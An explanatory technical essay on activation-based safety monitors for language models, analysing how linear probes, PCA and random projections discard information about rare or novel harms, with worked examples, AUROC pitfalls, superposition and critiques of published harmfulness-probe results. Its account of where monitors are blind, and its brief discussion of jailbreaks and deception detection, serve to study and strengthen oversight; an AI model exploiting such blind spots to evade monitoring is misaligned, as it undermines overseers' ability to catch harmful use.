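# How much safety-relevant information survives when a language model's activations are compressed to a few dimensions

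## Activations, monitors and what counts as a dimension

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token. These numbers carry information about the text, such as its language, its topic and often whether the writer wants help with a crime. Researchers in language processing first trained small classifiers on these lists to test whether a network had learned things like parts of speech, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. AI developers now use the same technique for safety. A monitor is a procedure that calculates a score from the numbers and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the numbers anyway.

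Most monitors that read a model's activations reduce thousands of numbers to one or a handful. It is unclear how much safety-relevant information survives this. In particular, a reduction fitted to familiar harms may discard information about harms that are rare or that nobody considered when choosing what to keep.

### From a token to a score

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer, and its length depends on the model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has 24 layers and activations of 896 numbers, according to Llorente-Saguer (2026), *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, has activations of 8,192 numbers.

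An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with 896 or 8,192 axes, and the number of axes is called the ambient dimension. A direction is a vector of length one in this space. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a single number. Projecting onto k directions gives k numbers, and the set of all weighted sums of those directions is a subspace.

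Monitors usually read the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the stream, Attn is the part of the layer that moves information between tokens, MLP is the part that transforms each token separately, and h′ is the stream after the first of these has added its output. Because layers add to the sum, what an early layer wrote can still be present much later. Nothing in the architecture makes one axis of the residual stream more meaningful than another, so a concept may lie along any slanted direction. This is why people in this field talk about directions and seldom about individual coordinates.

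For a prompt of 100 tokens, the residual stream of Qwen2.5-0.5B contains about 2.15 million numbers (100 tokens, 24 layers, 896 numbers each). To reduce these to one score, a monitor's designer first picks a layer, then turns its token activations into a single vector by using only the last token, averaging over all of them, or taking the largest value of each coordinate. The vector is then projected onto a direction. Information can be lost at any of these steps, so a weak result after projection does not by itself show that the projection caused the loss.

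The standard tool for the last step is the linear probe, a classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation:

score(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training usually means logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until examples labelled harmful score high and those labelled harmless score low. A further function often converts the score to a value between 0 and 1 without changing how the examples rank. The basic linear probe in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, scores a whole prompt by averaging w · x over its tokens.

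A simpler way to get w needs no training. Average the harmful activations, average the harmless ones, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

w = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The difference of class means uses only the centres of the two classes. Logistic regression also takes account of where individual examples fall, so it can find a better direction when the classes are stretched unevenly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this point in comparing the two methods. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference of means and gives less weight to directions along which each class is widely scattered. If both classes scatter equally in every direction, it gives the same direction as the difference of means.

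All these recipes produce a single direction, w. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, moving an activation any distance along the 895 dimensions perpendicular to w does not change the probe's score. Every linear probe therefore compresses activations to one dimension. Safety monitors that use linear probes already rely on this compression, so the open questions are which dimension they keep and who chose it.

More elaborate probes also produce a single score. Kramár and colleagues describe several that pass activations through a small neural network, or weight some tokens more heavily than others, before summing. The score need not come from a single direction. It can be a nonlinear function of every coordinate of the activation, so there may be no fixed set of directions that have no effect on it.

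### Choosing with labels and without

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation from each activation in a set, then finds the direction along which the results vary most. Each later direction is the one with the greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are called principal components (PCs), and keeping the top k compresses each activation to k numbers. PCA doesn't use labels. A random projection also compresses each activation to k numbers, but it chooses the k directions at random, without using the data. Llorente-Saguer uses one-dimensional versions of both as baselines, the first PC of activations from harmless prompts and a random unit vector.

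A method described as PCA may still use labels. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) runs PCA on 200 harmless prompts, so no harmful examples influence the resulting direction. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a variant that runs PCA on the differences between paired examples, one with the property of interest and one without. Because the pairing depends on labels, the result is more like a probe than ordinary PCA.

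Projecting activations on the first principal component (PC) can lose a distinction that projecting on the difference of class means preserves. Suppose each activation has only three numbers, with two harmless prompts at (−10, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) and two harmful ones at (−10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0). The first coordinate, which might reflect the language of the prompt, holds over 99.7% of the variance, so the first PC lies along it. Projecting on that PC gives −10 and 10 for both the harmful and the harmless pair, so the result can't be used to tell them apart. The difference of class means is (0, 1, 0), and projecting on it gives 1 for both harmful prompts and 0 for both harmless ones.

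Now suppose a prompt with activation (10, 0, 1) is harmful in a way that no one had labelled. The probe gives it 0, the same as a harmless prompt. The top two PCs don't distinguish it from harmless prompts either, because they cover only the first two coordinates. The full activation does, because every harmless prompt has a third coordinate of zero.

In this example, the activation contains the information, but neither compression preserves it. Even without compression, a monitor trained on known harms can fail to use it. If the monitor keeps all three coordinates and its direction is the difference of means over the four original prompts, the third coordinate still gets no weight, because the training examples did not differ along it. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing, and we can infer little about which other harms a probe would miss from its success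 on familiar ones.

### Four things called "dimension"

Papers in this area report that harmfulness or truth "is" one-dimensional, or low-dimensional, or not. They do not always mean the same quantity.

Some mean the spread of the data. Activations of 8,192 numbers may vary appreciably along far fewer directions, and the count of directions that hold most of the variance is the effective dimension. Ying and colleagues use "effective dimensionality" this way. A common measure is the effective rank, which Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, define as

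K = min { m : (s₁² + … + s_m²) / (s₁² + … + s_n²) ≥ τ }

The s are the singular values of a set of vectors, largest first. Each measures how much of the set lies along one of a series of perpendicular directions. For activations with their average subtracted, the squares of the singular values are proportional to the variances along the PCs. τ is the share of the sum of these squares, often called energy, that the researcher wants to retain. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1, which add up to 110. The first component alone holds 100/110, or 90.9%, and the first two hold 109/110, or 99.1%. The same vectors therefore count as one-dimensional (K = 1) if the researcher sets τ to 0.90 and two-dimensional (K = 2) if the researcher sets it to 0.95.

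The meaning of K also depends on which vectors go into the calculation. Shah and colleagues apply the formula to the weight vectors of 55 probes, one for each category of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. Their K therefore measures how much the probes' directions have in common, not how widely the activations spread. Even so, a low K can miss a probe whose direction differs from the rest. Suppose 54 of the 55 probes had the same unit vector and the last had one at right angles to it. The squared singular values would be 54 and 1, the first component would hold 98.2% of the energy, and K would be 1 at τ = 0.95, even though one category of harm had its own direction.

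A different quantity is the number of directions that carry a label. To count them, a researcher trains a probe, removes its direction from every activation by subtracting the projection,

x′ = x − ((x · w) / (w · w)) w

and trains a fresh probe on what is left, repeating until the new probe does no better than guessing. Removing directions until no linear classifier can recover the label goes by the name of concept erasure. The count may come out much higher than the number of directions a monitor needs. A label can leave traces along fifty directions while one is enough to read it, and under some conditions one direction provably suffices.

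Another count is the number of directions needed to control behaviour. To find it, researchers intervene while the model runs, adding a multiple of a direction to the activations (steering) or removing the direction (ablation), and check whether the output changes. Unlike the other counts, this one tests causation, but it shows less than people sometimes assume. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. A direction that predicts a label also need not be one the model uses.

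The last sense is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface that contains the data. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle fixes any point on it, but representing it takes two PCs, and projecting it onto a line makes points on opposite arcs coincide. So data with a low intrinsic dimension can still lose information when projected onto equally few straight directions. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) estimates intrinsic dimension with *TwoNN*, which needs only each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d with locally even density, the share of points whose second-nearest neighbour is less than μ times as far away as the nearest is 1 − μ^(−d). The median ratio of the two distances is then 2 for d = 1 and about 1.07 for d = 10,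 so in high dimensions the two neighbours are nearly equidistant.

There is reason to distrust estimates of intrinsic dimension in neural networks. In most networks, a layer can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that such a layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through it. Published estimates routinely rise over the early layers, so they cannot match the true intrinsic dimension, even allowing for a constant bias. An accurate estimate would still be of limited use for a linear monitor.

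### What a monitor is supposed to detect

"Harm probe" and "deception probe" are loose names, and at least five targets hide behind them.

A request can be judged harmful from its text alone, but the text may not reveal the user's intent. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question, and if nothing else in the conversation differs, the model computes the same activations for both, so no monitor of those activations could tell the two users apart. Much of the literature uses "intent" for labels that describe the request. Llorente-Saguer's harmful examples, for instance, come from public benchmarks of harmful instructions, and the harmless ones come from ordinary instructions and innocent prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, so the labels don't reflect any particular user's intent.

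A third target is whether the model is about to refuse. A model may refuse an innocent question about killing a computer process, or comply with a dangerous request because someone has removed its tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* treats harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts with separate directions. A monitor that detects refusal rather than harmfulness would be least useful after a successful jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get round the model's safety training.

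Research on deception has to distinguish whether a statement is false, whether the model believes it is false, and whether the model intends to deceive. A model that makes an honest mistake says something false without intending to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, even if they happen to be true. Its definition does not cover misleading truths or require an intent to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. By that standard, a model playing a liar in a story is a doubtful case. So is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, since this could be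 a mere reflex.

Some of these labels are harder to get than others. Anyone can check a statement against a document quoted earlier in the conversation. But when a model denies having a hidden goal, the same words can be a lie from one model and the truth from another, so labelling the denial requires knowing how the model was made. Intent is even harder to label, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. A probe compresses activations towards whatever its labels recorded, which may not be the property the probe is named after.

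### Scores, thresholds and unfamiliar data

The usual measure of a monitor's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one. The threshold determines both the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags, and the detection rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that it catches.

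The two summaries can differ widely. If 2% of harmless inputs score above every harmful one and the other 98% score below every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.98, but a monitor with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms detects no harmful inputs. AUROC can also hide a failure on one kind of harm. If 98% of harmful examples score above all harmless ones and the remaining 2%, all of one rare kind, score no differently from harmless text, the AUROC is still 0.99. The fairest way to compare a monitor that keeps one dimension with one that keeps fifty is to set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate and report detection separately for each kind of harm.

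Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a monitor and the data it is later run on. Kramár and colleagues test several kinds, including much longer prompts, conversations of many turns, and jailbreaks, all within the single field of cyberattacks. The harm itself can also be unfamiliar. A rare harm is one that the monitor's builders know about but that seldom appears in the training data, so its few labelled examples are among thousands that determine the probe's direction. A novel harm is absent from the training data and has no effect on the direction. If a probe misses a new kind of fraud in a very long conversation, the length alone could be the cause, and finding out requires a test that varies one thing at a time.

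## What theory says a projection keeps and loses

A monitor that reads the full activation can always project it first, so it can do anything that a monitor reading only the projection can do. The best possible monitor on the full activation is therefore at least as good as the best possible one on the projection. This is the data-processing inequality of information theory:

I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

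Here Y is the label (harmful or harmless), X is the activation, T(X) is any function of the activation, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, however many dimensions the activation has. A projection can therefore discard nearly all of an activation and still keep all of the activation's information about Y.

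The inequality concerns the best possible monitor, and a monitor trained on a few hundred examples may be far from that. Compression can even improve such a monitor, because it leaves fewer weights to fit to noise in the training data. In *Compressive classification and the rare eclipse problem*, Bandeira, Mixon and Recht (2014) trained classifiers to recognise crops and other vegetation in images with 200 wavelengths per pixel, and accuracy seemed to rise after they projected the data onto fewer dimensions. They suspected that projecting the data had reduced overfitting but did not establish the cause. So if a compressed monitor beats an uncompressed one, the projection has made the existing information easier to learn from without adding any.

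### One direction for one distinction

Suppose that harmless activations form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around a mean μ₀, and harmful ones form a cloud of the same shape around μ₁. The shape is described by a covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance along each axis and how the axes vary together. The logarithm of each cloud's density at a point x contains the term

−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

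To get the log-odds that x is harmful, subtract the harmless version from the harmful one. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the same for both classes and cancels. What remains is

log-odds(x) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

If harmful and harmless activations follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ, the probability that an activation is harmful depends only on its projection on w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), the direction that linear discriminant analysis calculates. Projecting onto w therefore reduces the activation to one number without losing any information about whether it is harmful.

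The AUROC follows from the gap between the two means along w, measured in standard deviations of either class. Call it d. If we draw one harmful and one harmless activation at random, their scores differ by d on average, with a variance of 2, so

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Including the factor Σ⁻¹ can greatly improve the separation between classes. For example, if two axes have within-class variances of 100 and 1, and the class means differ by 3 on each, the plain difference of means weights both axes equally and gives d ≈ 0.60, an AUROC of 0.66. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on the noisy axis to a hundredth of the weight on the other, which gives d ≈ 3.0 and an AUROC of 0.98. Both methods compress to one dimension, so most of the loss in the first case comes from a poor choice of direction.

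Real activations break the assumptions in at least two ways. The first is that harmful activations seldom form a single cluster. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) gives the formula for the class probabilities when there are any number of Gaussian classes with separate means and a common covariance. With K kinds of harm and one harmless class, recovering all the probabilities takes up to K projections. The 55 categories of Shah and colleagues would therefore need up to 55, though fewer would do if the means lie close to a common line or plane.

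The two classes may also differ in the shape of their clouds, in which case xᵀΣ⁻¹x no longer cancels and a score along a single direction can fail to separate them. Suppose both classes have the same mean in 100 dimensions, but the harmless class has variance 1 in every direction and the harmful one has variance 4. Every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, because both classes are centred on the same value. The squared distance from the mean separates them almost perfectly. It averages 100 for harmless activations and 400 for harmful ones, with standard deviations of about 14 and 57. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider equal covariance implausible in neural classifiers, because the output layer compares directions and so tends to stretch each class out from the origin along its own direction. They studied image classifiers, so the difference in shape between harmful and harmless prompts in a language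 model still has to be measured.

### What PCA discards

The first PC missed the harm in the earlier example with three-number activations, and the same can happen when the classes are overlapping clouds. Suppose axis one has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to harm. On axis two, each class has a variance of 1 and the class means differ by 3. If half the data is harmful, the gap between the means adds 2.25 to the variance of axis two, bringing it to 3.25. The first PC therefore lies along axis one and accounts for 97% of the variance, but its AUROC is 0.5. The second PC has an AUROC of 0.98. The harm direction would become the first PC only if the means differed by more than about 20 within-class standard deviations.

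Keeping a few more PCs does not always solve the problem. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) reproduces an example that Chang published in 1983, with two groups in 15 dimensions. The first two PCs do not reveal the groups, and separating them requires the first and last PCs. *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (2015) analyses a milder case, gene measurements from patients with two kinds of leukaemia. The sign of the second PC separates these patients perfectly. The first PC does not, probably because variation within one of the groups is larger than the gap between them.

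Language models have a few directions of very high variance. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with activations of 768 numbers, two directions hold 90% of the variance after block 3 (Salfati, 2026, *Variance Is Not Importance*). Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their top principal components (PCs) and let the model continue from there. This raised the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of next tokens over which it spreads its prediction, so lower is better. Perplexity was 47 without projection, 3,441 with 8 PCs, which hold about 95% of the variance, and still 145 with 256 PCs, which hold 99.9%.

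This is evidence that low-variance directions carry information the model uses to predict text. It is weaker evidence about monitors, because a monitor projects a copy of the activation and leaves the model alone, so errors do not build up from block to block as they could here. A yes-or-no label also takes far less information than predicting every next token. Salfati also compared the top 128 PCs of Mistral 7B's 4,096-dimensional activations with the 128 directions that best predict the final block's output, and found an overlap of 4%. If overlap means the share of squared length in common, two random sets of 128 directions would already overlap by about 3%, so choosing directions by variance was hardly better than choosing them at random.

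### Why rarity matters to PCA

How much variance a harm adds depends on how common it is. Suppose a fraction p of activations is harmful and the harm shifts them by δ along some direction. The shift is δ with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is pδ and its mean square is pδ², so its variance is

pδ² − (pδ)² = p(1 − p)δ²

The leukaemia analysis applies the same decomposition to whole covariance matrices. It multiplies the gap between the two groups' means by the product of the groups' frequencies.

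Suppose harmful prompts shift activations by 10 along one direction, where the variance within each class is 1. In a balanced laboratory set (p = 0.5), the shift adds 25 to the variance along that direction, for a total of 26. In traffic where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, it adds 0.01, for a total of 1.01. If an analyst keeps ten PCs and the tenth has a variance of 5, the harm direction is well above the cutoff in the laboratory set but well below it in the traffic. It reaches the cutoff when about 4% of the data is harmful. Finding harm in the top PCs of a half-harmful dataset is therefore no reason to expect it in the top PCs of real traffic.

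When the harm becomes rarer, a probe along the right direction in the full activations still separates the classes by 10 standard deviations, and its AUROC does not depend on p. The loss comes from using variance to choose which directions to keep. Fitting the PCs to a balanced set avoids this loss, but only for harms known well enough to include in the set.

There is a further obstacle when PCA has to find the direction from a finite sample. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the threshold for a simple model in which noise has a variance of 1 in each of D dimensions and one direction has some extra variance β. With n samples, the top PC carries information about that direction only if

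β > √(D / n)

Below the threshold, the correlation between the top PC and the true direction tends to zero as D and n grow. For D = 4,096, n needs to exceed about 7 when β = 25 and about 41 million when β = 0.01. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, since the result holds in the limit of large samples and dimensions. They also overstate how well PCA works on real activations, because many other directions there have a variance far above 1.

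With labels, the same direction is much easier to find. We can estimate it by subtracting the harmless mean from the average of m harmful activations. Harmless data is plentiful, so we can treat the harmless mean as known exactly. The estimate is then the true difference between the means, with squared length 100, plus noise with squared length about 4,096/m. At m = 41 the two squared lengths are about equal, and the estimated direction still separates the classes by about 7 standard deviations. If someone knows what to label, 41 labelled examples therefore locate the direction better than millions of unlabelled prompts.

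### Random projection and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Because it ignores the data, a random projection has no bias against rare or unknown harms. What it does is weaken every distinction. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and are whitened, which means rescaled so that each class has a variance of 1 in every direction. Let the class means be 10 standard deviations apart, which makes the AUROC practically 1. A random subspace of 10 dimensions contains on average 10/4,096 of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the gap shrinks to about

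10 × √(10 / 4,096) ≈ 0.49

The noise along each remaining direction still has a variance of 1. Even the best linear score in the ten dimensions then has an AUROC of about 0.64. Keeping a gap of 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98, would take about 369 random dimensions.

This may seem to conflict with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which people often cite in support of random projection. The lemma says that a random projection to k dimensions, rescaled by √(D/k), can preserve the squared distances between n points to within a factor of 1 ± ε. In the version that the 2026 textbook by Bandeira and colleagues proves, it is enough that

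k ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The lemma is useful because k does not depend on the original dimension D, but k is still large. For 1,000 activations, it is about 1,600 at a tolerance of 20% and about 5,900 at 10%, which is more dimensions than the activations originally had. The formula requires at least 17 dimensions for even a single pair of points, so it guarantees nothing at ten. Better methods can improve the constants, but not the general dependence on ln(n)/ε². *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proved over nearly the full range of ε that some sets of points need that many dimensions, up to a constant factor, under any map, linear or not. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) settled the remaining range and showed that a linear map attains the bound.

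Even where the lemma applies, preserving the distances between activations does not guarantee that harmful and harmless ones stay separate. In the whitened example, the typical squared distance is 8,192 (2 × 4,096) between two harmless activations and 8,292 between a harmless and a harmful one, only 1.2% more. A projection can therefore preserve every distance to within 20% and still mix the two classes. Rescaling doesn't help, because multiplying by about 20 restores the shrunken gap to about 10 but increases the scatter within each class by the same factor.

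The lemma covers points, and a class is a cloud. The 2014 paper by Bandeira and colleagues addresses clouds directly and asks how many random dimensions keep two balls apart. If the balls have radii r₁ and r₂ and their centres are a distance c apart in D dimensions, the answer is roughly

k ≥ D × ((r₁ + r₂) / c)²

plus a term of order √D. When the radii add up to half the distance, the leading term is 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions, and when they add up to a tenth, it is 41. Our two whitened classes are much harder to keep apart. Nearly all of each class lies about 64 from its centre (√4,096), so balls large enough to contain them would overlap heavily at a distance of 10, and the bound offers no help. One direction chosen with labels still separates them perfectly.

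The same paper gives one toy example where PCA needs fewer dimensions than random projection and another where it needs more. In the first, two balls sit on opposite sides of the origin. PCA finds the single line through both centres, while random projection may need many dimensions. In the second, a pair of small balls sits on each of the D axes, so the variance is equal in every direction and PCA gives no basis for dropping any of them. A random projection to a number of dimensions of order log D still keeps all 2D balls apart if they are small enough. Random projection would therefore suit data in which many kinds of harm form tight, well-separated clusters.

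The figure of 0.64 assumes whitened activations, but real activations are not whitened. A random projection of raw activations mixes all directions together, so the high-variance ones dominate the result, and the projection shares some of PCA's bias toward them. Distinctions along high-variance directions survive better than the whitened calculation predicts, and those along low-variance directions survive worse.

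### Many harms and one score

A monitor for "harm" usually has to cover many kinds at once. Suppose harmless activations have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, and each of 25 kinds of harm shifts the mean by 5 along its own axis, at right angles to the others. A probe dedicated to any one kind would have an AUROC above 0.999. A single probe trained by difference of means on an equal mixture of all 25 does much worse. The average harmful activation is 5/25 = 0.2 on each axis, which gives a direction of length 1, so each kind of harm scores 5 × 0.2 = 1 on average and the AUROC is 0.76. A 26th kind of harm on a new axis would score 0 on average, for an AUROC of 0.5.

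Unequal frequencies make the rare kinds harder to detect. If one of the 25 kinds makes up only 1% of the harmful training examples and the others share the rest, the rare kind's separation falls to 0.25 and its AUROC to 0.57. The AUROC for each of the others stays at 0.76, so the pooled AUROC hardly changes.

The loss is greater at a fixed false-alarm rate. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the averaged direction catches about 9% of each of the 25 equally common harms. A monitor that keeps all 25 projections and raises an alarm when any one of them is high can catch about 95% at the same false-alarm rate. Reducing the 25 projections to one number therefore loses most of the information. Both monitors catch only 1% of the 26th kind of harm, the same rate at which they flag harmless text.

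The 26th harm is an example of a general limit on linear projections. Just as a linear probe ignores every shift perpendicular to its direction, a linear projection from D dimensions to k removes all shifts within a subspace of at least D − k dimensions, and no later processing can recover them. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, that subspace has at least 4,086 dimensions when k is 10 and at least 3,596 when k is 500. PCA discards the directions along which the fitted data varied least, and these may be the wrong ones to discard. In *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, Tveten (2019) proved that for data with two variables, the projection with the least variance is the most sensitive to changes in the data, and found the same tendency in simulations with more variables.

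### Whether a new harm would be at right angles to the old ones

Invisible shifts can exist without any real harm producing one. A new harm may share something with familiar ones, such as a general representation of hurting people or breaking rules, and a probe trained on the familiar ones would then respond to it. This is the main argument for expecting probes to generalise. To include it in the calculation, we can give every harm the same total shift of 5, with a part of length c along an axis common to all harms and the rest along the harm's own axis. We then train the difference of means on 25 kinds of harm, as before, and test it on a 26th.

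| Length of shared part (c) | AUROC, known harms | AUROC, new harm | New harm caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 72% |

At c = 2, the shared part accounts for only 16% of the squared length of the shift (4/25), yet the monitor's AUROC on the new harm is 0.90. Averaging over many kinds of harm helps because it largely cancels the private parts while preserving the shared part. But the same monitor catches less than a third of the new harm at a 1% false alarm rate.

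Chance overlap between directions is too small to replace a shared component. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a shift of 5 in a random direction would move the score by 0.08 and give an AUROC of 0.52. Optimists and pessimists about probes therefore disagree about the size of c, which theory doesn't determine. Researchers have looked for shared components in deception by measuring activations. A shared component could also be an incidental feature of the training examples, such as the phrasing of benchmark prompts, and a probe that relied on it would fail on a new harm with different phrasing.

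### More features than dimensions

All the results so far take the activation as given. The theory of superposition bears on whether a rare harm leaves a usable trace in the activation in the first place. In this theory, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap. The theory usually assumes that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls this assumption at best a useful approximation.

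The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-feature example in which a nonlinear estimate recovers more of a feature than any linear one. Each feature is independently present (1) or absent (0), and both are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The nonlinear estimate of f₁ is h when h is positive and 0 otherwise. It is wrong only when both features are present, which is uncommon if each is rare. When each is present 1% of the time, this estimate accounts for about 99% of the variance of f₁. The best linear estimate accounts for only 50% at any frequency, because half the variance of h comes from f₂. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score need not mean that a feature is absent.

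The 50% figure makes the example look worse for monitors than it is, because a monitor only needs to rank inputs, not reconstruct the value of f₁. If f₁ is a harm, h ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.995, and a threshold of 0.5 catches 99% of the harmful inputs with no false alarms. The monitor fails when f₂ is also present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither feature is present, and no method can recover the harm from h. A harm that tends to occur with an overlapping feature could therefore be hard to detect, even if the probe did well on examples of the harm by itself.

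What happens to rare features depends on how much room there is. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze 10,000 artificial features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. A purely linear network would keep the top PCs and discard everything else. The networks they trained, which pass the output through a simple nonlinearity, always represented more features than the layer had dimensions, but in narrow layers they still left many out. Every feature got an appreciable direction only above a critical width of order

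E × ln(n / E)

where n is the number of features and E the average number present in one input. When some features were more frequent than others, the network represented the frequent ones first and the rare ones last, and frequent features suffered less interference. Leaving out a feature costs the network an error roughly in proportion to how often the feature occurs, so it loses little by leaving out a rare one.

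*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead emphasises that rare features are easy to store in superposition because they seldom collide with others. The two accounts are compatible, because rare features get directions in a wide enough layer, though with more interference, and are the first to be lost in a layer that is too narrow. It is hard to tell which case applies to a real language model, because nobody knows n or E. With a million features, the formula gives about 920 if 100 are present at a time, which is well below 4,096, but about 6,900 if 1,000 are present.

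The toy result concerns how often a feature occurs in the network's training data, which can differ from how often it occurs in the traffic being monitored. Requests about nerve agents may be very rare in a company's traffic even though chemistry and poisoning are common topics in the training text. A harm that is new to the monitor also does not necessarily require a new feature. A novel fraud may combine impersonation, urgency and bank details, all of which the model already represents. For harms of this kind, the relevant information is more likely to be lost in the compression or missed by the probe than to be absent from the activation.

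Superposition also helps explain why severe compression loses information. Suppose 100,000 features share 4,096 dimensions. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, implies that some pair of directions must overlap by at least 0.015, where 1 means identical. If overlaps are typically about that size and have random signs, 100 other features of equal strength add noise about 15% as large as the feature being read, which is easy to tolerate. After a random projection to 10 dimensions, typical overlaps rise to about 0.32, and the same 100 features add noise about three times as large as the feature. A single direction fitted to the feature in the full space avoids this because it keeps the small overlaps, but only for that feature.

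## Measured dimension of harmfulness and refusal

How well a probe detects a new harm depends largely on c, the part of the harm's effect on activations it shares with familiar harms. Researchers can estimate c by fitting a separate direction to each category of harm and checking how closely the directions agree. They have done this for harmfulness and refusal, and the results range from a single direction to nearly one per category.

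### Fifty-five probes and one safe set

Shah and colleagues trained their 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each probe had ten harmful questions from its own category, and all 55 shared ten harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The probes took the output of each layer's attention step as input, because probes on the residual stream did slightly worse. On held-out data they averaged an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.97.

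At every layer except the second-to-last, the 55 weight vectors had an effective rank of 1 at τ = 0.95. If all the vectors had the same length and every pair had the same cosine, that cosine would have to be about 0.95. The result was weaker in a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where the rank reached 1 only at lower values of τ.

Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a low-rank linear subspace. One reason to doubt this is that all 55 probes use the same ten safe prompts. Each probe's direction runs roughly from the average of those prompts to the average of ten harmful ones, so any peculiarity of the safe prompts affects every direction. If the harmful and safe averages differed only by chance, two probes with separate safe sets would have a cosine near 0. With a shared safe set, the expected cosine would be 0.5, because half of each direction's squared length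 comes from the same safe average. The first component of the 55 directions would then hold 51% of the energy.

Chance can't explain a figure of 95%, but a systematic difference between the datasets could. The harmful prompts are questions from one source, and the harmless ones are miscellaneous instructions from another. If phrasing or format shifts the activations, all 55 probes will learn that shift. When Shah and colleagues ran the probes on text from a third dataset, some of the highest-scoring words were hard to connect with harm. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

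They also tested the probes on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems, counting a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Accuracy averaged 0.65 across layers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Most errors were missed harmful requests, especially in the earliest and latest layers. In the earlier model of shared and private parts, a cosine of 0.95 between categories corresponds to c ≈ 4.9 out of 5, so a monitor should catch nearly every example of a new harm. But the probes transferred poorly, which suggests that much of what they shared was specific to the datasets rather than related to harm. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a threshold fitted to one dataset can be wrong for another even when the direction still ranks prompts well.

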